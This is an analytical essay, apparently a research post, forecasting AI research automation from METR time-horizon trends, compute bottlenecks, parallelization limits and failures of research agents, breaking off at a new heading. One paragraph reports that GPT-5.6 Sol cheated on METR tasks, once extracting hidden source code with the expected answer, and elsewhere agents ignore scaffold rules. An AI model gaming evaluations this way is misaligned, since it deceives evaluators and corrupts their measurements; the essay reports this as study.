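The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that much of the recent growth came as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. A company can multiply this spending quickly while it is a small part of the total, but not once it is a large part.

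By November 2026 that hadn't happened. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the rate in the post's title. The prediction still has a year to run, and the mechanism is plausible, so this is weak evidence against it.

Forecasts of slower growth have been too low so far. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of one work week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra with more than a month of the year left.

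The growth could also continue only in areas that companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both areas, and programs can check the answers in them. METR's software tasks fall into the first. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before the current kind of reasoning models.

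Even if models keep improving at a steady pace, their horizons may not grow steadily. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's older tasks covered. We can't tell from the existing curve how much harder month-long tasks will be for AI than week-long ones. If they are barely harder, the horizon will jump from a week to a month, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, but if they are much harder, it will stall.

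An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR couldn't estimate where growth might level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The fit is therefore a good reason to expect a few more doublings, but a much weaker one for expecting eight.

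### How long is long enough?

Suppose GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a work-month as 167 hours, and a work-year is about 2,000. The number of doublings needed is then

$$\log_2\frac{167}{40}\approx2.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{2000}{40}\approx5.6.$$

If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months from November 2026, it reaches one work-month after about 7 months, around July 2027, and one work-year after 20 months, around July 2028. If it doubles every 7 months, it reaches those lengths after 14 and 40 months, in early 2028 and early 2030. The original paper's forecast for a one-month horizon was between late 2028 and early 2031.

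Uncertainty about the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were just as uncertain, the two ends of its interval would give dates 13 months apart at the current pace.

The task horizon at which AI counts as having automated research, whether a month or a year, is a judgement call, and forecasters have changed their minds about it. Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because of how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because he had measured how long a horizon a company needs. This is a weakness of the whole approach, since forecasters can lower the threshold whenever a model seems more useful than its horizon would suggest.

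The cut, a factor of three, shifts the date by only 1.6 doublings, which is less than six months at the current pace and eleven months at the old one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by more than that. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's is 8 hours, and a year is 8 doublings away. AI would reach a one-year horizon around April 2029 at the current pace or July 2031 at the old one. If the ratio is a tenth, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would take one more doubling. Kokotajlo's median date for AC is much earlier, November 2027, but his forecast now relies mainly on coding uplift, and his model assumes that AI will speed up its own development.

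One argument for a shorter threshold is that companies can divide up their work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task. If a year-long project splits into week-long pieces that somebody can check, an agent with a one-week horizon may be enough. But dividing the project well and checking the pieces require the kind of judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

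One reason to want a longer threshold is that people who already know a codebase work faster in it than newcomers. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some of METR's own software problems as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to only 2 to 8 hours of work by an experienced employee. Making up that difference would take 8 to 15 months at the current pace. An AI that has worked on a company's code for months might not need the longer horizon if it can remember what it has learned.

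### Work without a score

The assumption that METR's tasks can stand in for research is the hardest to defend. To address this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, models improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

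This is the best evidence that research skills will follow the same trend with a delay. It is weaker because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, and METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when a program does.

In the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a test requires deciding what evidence would settle a question, which is close to what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

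The models' designs still clearly improved. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs were useful. Perhaps a design can meet the minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run. Usefulness is the stricter standard and the relevant one for a takeoff forecast, since an evaluation that nobody runs doesn't speed up research.

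In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. It is probably the same test that METR (2026) used in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, a collection of human-rated arguments on conceptual questions. The model only has to tell good arguments from bad ones, as an AI reviewer of research papers would, without producing anything original. A company that hopes to run many agents and keep the best result depends on this skill, so the shortfall makes that approach less likely to work.

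Neither task gives a horizon in hours. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who ran the shadow evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's research, offers another comparison. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on this work, about a fifteenth of a work week.

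In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. Naam puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

These gaps may have causes other than poor judgement. If OpenAI measures its tasks by how long its own staff would take, the difference between staff and outside contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That might cover the whole fifteenfold gap at 50%, and it would reduce OpenAI's 33-fold gap at 80% to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also had to infer METR horizons for these models from their scores on an index of other benchmarks.

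The need for judgement doesn't fully explain which kinds of task agents failed either. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Inference code is engineering work that a program can usually test. At least part of the difference between METR's tasks and a company's work is therefore ordinary difficulty.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is more worrying for the extrapolation, because a fixed difference in context can't explain a widening gap. But four months is a short period, and staff who come to trust their agents may start giving them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

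### A shorter horizon for judgement

Suppose the horizon on judgement-heavy research is now 4 hours, a tenth of the measured one. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. If judgement improves as fast as everything else, AI reaches any given task length, whether a work-month or a work-year, 12 months later than the standard extrapolation predicts.

If judgement improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing. The table shows the months from November 2026 until a 50% horizon reaches each length.

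| Horizon now | Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (measured tasks) | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 40 hours (measured tasks) | 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 4 hours (judgement-heavy work) | 3.6 months | 19 months | 32 months |
| 4 hours (judgement-heavy work) | 7 months | 38 months | 63 months |

If horizons grow at the slower doubling time on judgement-heavy work and the faster one on measured tasks, the tenfold gap between them grows to more than ninetyfold within two years. AI would reach a one-year horizon on measured tasks in mid-2028, when its horizon on judgement-heavy work would still be about 30 hours. It would not reach a one-year horizon on judgement-heavy work until early 2032.

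So a forecaster who accepts the tenfold gap adds either one year or three and a half years to the date when AI reaches a task horizon of one work-year, depending on a slope that nobody has measured. The messiness results suggest that the slope is the same, while OpenAI's internal record suggests that it is shallower. METR's ratings on evaluation design rose substantially in a year, but the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings of the task horizon.

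If people keep making the research decisions, agents can take over engineering on the schedule in the table's first row. The shorter judgement horizon then matters mainly for the SAR milestone.

### What the horizon already counts

Drift and poor backtracking on METR's own tasks already shorten the measured horizon, and they affect its trend too. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Improvement in local backtracking is therefore part of the trend, and extrapolating the trend assumes that this improvement will continue.

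METR's measurement misses some drift. Agents work faster than people, so a task that takes a person 30 hours may take an agent less than a day, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to follow their instructions for six days. METR's scoring programs also don't count a broken rule, such as a length limit, if breaking it doesn't affect the result they check.

Breaking a rule can even lengthen a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A forecaster who uses a measured horizon without adjusting it therefore relies on the evaluators to have caught the cheating.

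METR's tasks mostly don't test project-level backtracking. METR confirmed that a person could complete each of the original tasks before using it, so an agent might have to abandon an approach, but it never had to conclude that the question was hopeless or replace it with a better one. The agent on the TabPFN project faced that decision after 14 hours and handled it badly. METR also checks that each agent had a large enough budget, so its runs are weak evidence of whether an agent can plan how to use its budget.

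METR's tasks also don't test whether an agent can judge the bar for good research or choose which question to work on, because the instructions and the scoring program define success in advance. A forecaster need not adjust the measured horizon for ordinary drift and local backtracking, but the failures that the tasks miss call for a separate horizon with its own doubling time. To estimate one, METR would need to give several generations of models the same set of judgement tasks, which would have to vary widely in length.

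## Bottleneck arguments

Agents' time horizons on engineering tasks could keep doubling without research as a whole speeding up much. Research also requires judging what to try and when to give up, which agents are bad at. If better engineering can't make up for poor judgement, then judgement limits how fast research can go, however fast the other work becomes.

Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Judgement may take so little time that people can keep providing it, or agents may get better at it. A company could also make up for poor judgement by running more experiments, if it has enough processors.

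### Amdahl's law

Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument with Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If a share $s$ of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes $k$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

If a fifth of research stays at human speed and the rest goes a hundred times as fast, the overall speed-up is $1/(0.2+0.008)\approx4.8$. Even if the automated part took no time, the speed-up would be only 5.

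Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if many hard bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do would speed up progress only a little. That would require much more than a fifth of the work to stay at human speed. With a fifth at human speed, research would still go 4.8 times as fast, which few forecasters would consider a small gain. About half of the work would have to stay at human speed to keep the overall speed-up below twofold.

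In *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers how their work divides up. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their accounts suggest that these tasks take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took much longer. Measured in hours, judgement could be well under a fifth of the work, which would put the ceiling on the speedup above 5.

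Hours may be a poor measure of judgement, though. The researchers described their work as a loop in which a strange result leads to a new hypothesis and another experiment. One of them thought that writing the code yourself, and noticing every decision it involves, was part of doing good research. If so, a researcher who hands over the engineering still has to do some of the thinking they used to do while writing the code.

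Unreliable agents also create new work for people. All four participants who discussed reliability said someone would have to inspect the AI's output. If inspection takes a tenth as long as the whole project used to, human work rises from a fifth to three tenths of the original project time, and the maximum speedup falls from 5x to 3.3x.

Companies can respond by having people specialise in judgement. A researcher who used to spend one day a week on it can spend all five days on it and direct five times as many projects. This gain is already included in Amdahl's law as the ceiling of 5. Specialising raises the ceiling only if it also improves the judgement, for example by having the best researchers decide for everyone, which companies probably do already.

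### Is the human share shrinking?

The interviews are now useful mainly as history. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two others expected agents to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did so after two years. All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before creating hypotheses and analysing results, which is what has happened.

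Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed, but if that share falls, the ceiling on the speedup rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a human-only share that shrinks as technology improves but never reaches zero. If the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the improvement, a hundredfold improvement cuts it from 20% to 2% and raises the ceiling from 5 to 50.

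For engineering, the share is clearly shrinking. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots for short snippets of code, and agents later wrote entire files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects further evidence. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

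The same paper cites more direct evidence on judgement, a comparison by Anthropic of its models with human researchers in making AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. So good judgement probably won't remain exclusive to humans. But agents can make many good decisions and still run a project badly. In the shadow evaluations, for example, the graders found the opening hypotheses reasonable but rejected the papers.

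To track the change, Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of a company's research spending that goes to compute, which should rise as agents take over from staff. Companies could calculate this share from their accounts. But it could also rise because a company runs bigger training runs, so on its own it can't show that agents are doing more of the work.

The remaining share may also become harder to reduce. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far taken the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, a new model may speed up research a lot at first and much less once it has made the improvements it can.

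### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law also assumes that extra work of one kind can't make up for too little of another. Economists use a more general formula in which this is a matter of degree. For research output $Y$, compute $K$ and labour $L$, it is

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At $\rho=1$, the inputs are interchangeable. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, so more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. When $\rho$ is below zero, the scarce input limits output however much the other input grows.

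If compute is fixed at $K=1$, $\rho$ is negative and labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero and $Y$ approaches a ceiling of $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ceiling is 2 when $\rho=-1$ and 32 when $\rho=-0.2$. The table also gives the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company uses $\sigma$% more compute per worker.

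| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice between 0 and −0.2 makes less than a twofold difference early in takeoff and becomes decisive only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

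Amdahl's law is the case $\rho=-1$. If $K$ stands for human judgement, with a weight of 0.2, and $L$ for everything AI can do, a hundredfold increase in $L$ multiplies output by 4.8, as before. With $\rho=-0.2$, it multiplies output by 27. Applying Amdahl's law to research therefore assumes that extra experiments are a very poor substitute for judgement.

They may be right. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. That would hold back a company with mediocre agents, but it would also make each improvement in the agents' ability worth more than we would estimate by just counting researchers.

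### Estimates that point both ways

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the formula, which was meant for whole economies and industries, to AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by buying a lot more of it per researcher, and the size of the response gives $\sigma$. The estimate was 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

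They then assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and that progress depends on how many of these the company can run. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This time they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

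The same purchases can thus look like free choice or dependence, and the data are too poor to show which. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

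The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but any value below 1 implies a ceiling. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ceiling for 0.89 would be above 300, so it might not matter in practice.

Compute can stop progress from accelerating even if it doesn't impose a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case without a ceiling, $\rho=0$. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute, and use that share as compute's weight in research. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, returns fall to a third of their usual value. This puts all their estimates of $r$, the returns to software research, below 1, where progress slows down. Forethought's median of 1.2 also allows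 for compute limits, but it counts AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

Ho and Whitfill suggest improving these estimates by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Using AI agents in place of the researchers would make the experiment cheaper, but it would measure how well agents cope with scarce compute, and people might cope better.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

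In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues there is a good chance compute won't slow takeoff until its late stages. Economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research.

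Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of them also look only a year or so ahead. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful, and automated researchers might do that in weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

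Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, training runs having grown faster than the supply of chips. This is decent evidence against a strict limit, but it is weaker if the leading companies increased their share of the world's chips, since the number of experiments per company may then have fallen much less.

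Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible in themselves. He thinks a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely make progress more than ten times as fast as today, because the researchers would have better ideas, design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early. He concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, though he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

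The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked most of these skills. Davidson's argument may hold for superintelligent researchers but still be too optimistic about the start of takeoff. At that point, companies could have millions of agents that write code very well but don't know when to stop an experiment, and these agents would run into the compute limit sooner than superintelligent researchers would.

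### Do small experiments carry over?

A company can make up for an agent's poor research taste by running more experiments, if each one takes little compute. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, and one in twenty of an agent's. On average, the researcher tests 5 ideas per success and the agent tests 20. If a test takes a thousandth of the compute of a full training run, the agent's 15 extra tests use 1.5% of a run, which hardly matters. If a reliable test takes a tenth of a run, they use one and a half runs. The extra compute needed to make up for poor taste therefore depends on the size of the smallest reliable test, and the company also needs a score that shows which ideas passed.

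Some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho describes experiments with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. At $10^{15}$ operations, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach the same performance, and at $3\times10^{16}$ it needed 26 times less. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

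*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) similarly concluded that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, experiments that use little compute can replace research taste mainly for minor improvements.

Ho also argues that automated researchers may need bigger training runs, not just experiments, to reproduce much of past progress. Two ideas whose benefits grow with scale account for most of the measured efficiency gain between LSTMs and modern Transformers, so much of what looks like the output of research may have come from scaling up a few old ideas. But the experiments behind these measurements stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, and the estimates are extrapolated to $10^{23}$. Progress from better data may also depend less on scale.

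Ho and Davidson disagree less about the outcome than their arguments suggest. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of nearly the same event, in which effective training compute grows by that much within a year without new hardware.

### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a company may not be able to use all its automated researchers at once. Unlike a second car factory, a second team that does the same research as the first adds nothing new. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models leave this out by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

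Some experiments can't start until others have finished. If a project needs ten rounds of experiments and each round takes three days, the project takes a month no matter how many agents work on it. The agents also have to choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that help with this. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many agents.

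Takeoff depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing supply of researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the supply of researchers grows, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

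Poor judgement tightens these limits. An agent with weak taste may need thirty rounds where a good researcher needs ten, and so take three months on a project instead of one. More agents can try more ideas within each round, but they can't act on results that don't exist yet. Copies of the same model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but considers the present lack of diversity a severe limitation.

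Researchers have barely studied the size of this effect. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period to see when extra agents only duplicate work. That problem is scored automatically, so the result would probably overstate how much extra agents would help on open-ended projects, where the group also has to agree on what counts as progress.

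### Narrow and broad acceleration

A weakness slows the feedback loop only if AI research depends on the missing skill. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at most other work. Agents' failures in other sciences may matter little for the start of takeoff, but they matter more for its end if the end is defined as AI that is better than people at virtually everything.

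AI research itself can be just as uneven. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the total compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute use to zero, the total only halves. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked work also has little room for improvement, since code that already runs at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

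AI research agents are strong at engineering but weak at choosing research directions. This record fits a temporary spurt of progress better than a uniformly slow takeoff. To forecasters, the first months of a spurt would look the same as those of a lasting acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. If AI did not make Anthropic's staff more productive then but had quadrupled their productivity by 2026, each point raised productivity by about 9% (since $1.09^{16}\approx4$), which is less than the required 15%.

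The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output rises by less than labour uplift, so the true average is probably below 9%. But the current figure could be higher than the average. If the uplift had gone from 2 to 4 over the last five points alone, the current figure would be 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think returns have been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them add that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

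### Poor taste when compute is scarce

The bottlenecks in judgement and compute make each other worse. Suppose progress is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, as in the AI Futures Project's model, and throughput follows the formula above with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\rho=-0.2$. If a company's agents turn out to have half the taste it expected, it has to double its throughput to keep to its plan, but it can't get more processors.

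If labour and compute both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, the company needs 4.5 times as much labour to double its throughput. If it already has 100 times its original labour, doubling throughput takes another 21-fold increase. Beyond about 14,000 times the original labour, throughput is more than half of its ceiling of 32, so no amount of labour can double it. Beyond only about 140 times the original labour, adding more can't fully offset the 4.9-fold loss from never abandoning a dead end.

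Wasted experiments do the most harm when agents have made labour abundant. While people write the code and processors stand idle, a bad experiment wastes some staff time. Once agents write the code in minutes and experiments queue for processors, a bad experiment takes processor time from a better one. Someone who expects a tight compute limit should therefore give more weight to the agents' poor judgement, and can't also assume that running many more experiments will make up for it.

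Agents can offset part of this waste, because making code more efficient is verifiable work that they do well. When labour is abundant, cutting the compute per experiment by a factor of 4.9 would offset the whole loss from never abandoning a dead end. But this works only as long as agents keep finding such savings.

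## Which failures are likely to yield to scaling

People who expect agents' poor judgement to stop holding back research usually say that scaling will fix it. But "scaling" can mean several things, and some failures may respond to one kind of scaling and not to another.

AI companies can do larger training runs, which tend to improve most skills together. They can do more reinforcement learning, which needs many scored attempts at a task. They can use more computation on each task by letting a model reason for longer or running many attempts. They can also improve the scaffold.

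A better scaffold helps existing models within days, so a failure it can fix causes only a short delay. Extra computation per task also helps immediately, but the company has to pay for it on every project. Larger training runs and more reinforcement learning take longer, and how quickly they reduce a failure affects $m$, the rate at which taste grows with effective compute.

For each failure, forecasters can ask whether developers have a fast and reliable score to train on, whether newer models already do better, and whether a scaffold can supply the missing skill. Companies usually change several parts of training between one model and the next, so forecasters can rarely tell from an improvement alone which kind of scaling caused it.

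### Changing the reasoning, the model and the scaffold

Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the shadow evaluations, did small tests of several of these changes. Before the main runs, they gave both research questions to Opus 4.8 with its reasoning turned off. The agents skimmed the literature and finished within a few days, and their papers were so poor that the team didn't ask the original researchers to grade them. With reasoning set to extra-high, the agents reviewed the literature in depth, wrote better and worked until closer to the deadline.

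But the same failures appeared at both settings. Longer reasoning seems to have improved the work within each step more than the decisions that shape a whole project. This is only suggestive, because the team also revised the scaffold after the pilots. For example, the pilot agents settled on an approach too soon, so the team added the rule about minimum exploration time that later agents ignored. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect more reasoning to help further, but doubt that more time or money would. They didn't use the highest setting because agents often timed out on it.

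The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, to repair the scaffold so that the failures would not happen again. It had the pilot results, the full agent log and the scaffold's documentation. It put too much weight on a single run, the same mistake the agents had made in their research when they drew large conclusions from small experiments. It also made broad changes and swapped rules without fixing the main problems.

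Agents can improve scaffolds when they have a score to measure each change against. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which an agent changes its own code or tools, tests each change on a benchmark and keeps those that score higher. Fable 5 had no such benchmark for open-ended research. Anthropic had also deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to the failure.

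The most informative test was a rerun of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Nearly all the instructions were in one file that the model read on every turn. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the scaffold restarted the agent with the review. These changes addressed forgotten instructions and early stopping.

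The agent then ran out of money instead, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had used most of the budget testing hypotheses, so it scaled up a candidate late and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The draft had misformatted figures, no appendices and no novel contribution, and its experiments were again too small.

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly improved on Opus 4.8 in its choice of data. It found and used a dataset that had shifted in the real world, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

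The rerun changed both the model and the scaffold, and the team spent less time tuning the new scaffold, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes. The rerun does suggest that forgotten rules and early stopping weren't the main reasons the original paper failed. A scaffold can prevent both problems and the agent may still be unable to identify which experiment would settle the question.

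### Instruction drift and lost context

Drift should be among the easiest failures to train away. A program can check whether a paper is under nine pages or whether an agent used a particular tool, so developers can score long tasks on whether the agent followed instructions it received at the start.

Scaffolds are also changing how agents remember. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental Codex feature that replaces repeated summaries with notes the model keeps as its context fills up. The model can also search the older text, including messages and test results that the notes leave out. This is aimed at the cause Kirgis and colleagues thought most likely, since a rule that the summary dropped would still be in the searchable history.

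Newer models are also much better at finding things in long texts. On a retrieval test with 512,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, a sevenfold drop in errors in one generation. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's follow-up message for a new goal and lost the original constraints, and that Astra does this less.

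Retrieval isn't quite the missing skill, though, because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to search for it, and notes help only if the agent wrote down what it would later need. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8 and two other leading models played a complex board game 30 times with a scratchpad for lessons and didn't improve.

A scaffold can prevent drift from plain rules by repeating them on every turn, as Codex did in the rerun, or by rejecting a ten-page paper. Rules such as "explore thoroughly" are harder to enforce, because a program can't easily check whether the agent explored anything, only how many hours it spent. Once scaffolds enforce the plain rules, the remaining drift will mostly come from poor judgement.

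### Resource awareness

Time and money are easy to measure. Restarting agents is a crude but common remedy for early stopping. Kirgis and colleagues report that the people running PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents train small language models, had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Lee and colleagues likewise relaunched their agents up to five times.

Restarting an agent makes it continue but doesn't give it anything useful to do. The agents in the main shadow evaluations got an extra 24 hours and still produced papers that the experts rejected.

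Jaffe and Sherburn tried a less crude version in TasteVal, their benchmark of experimental taste. A modified scaffold kept Opus 5.0 from going idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often used the extra thinking to predict results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment. With the change, the experiment compute needed for the same result fell by a factor of about 1.38, but total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the compute reduction runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It includes 1, so there may be no real saving.

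Newer models also make better use of a long run without this help. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution after the first 30 of 40 processor hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

Overspending also has an obvious partial fix. A scaffold could have reserved $1,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's budget for scaling up and writing. The agent would still have had to decide when it had explored enough, but a bad decision would have done less damage.

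### Backtracking on a task with a score

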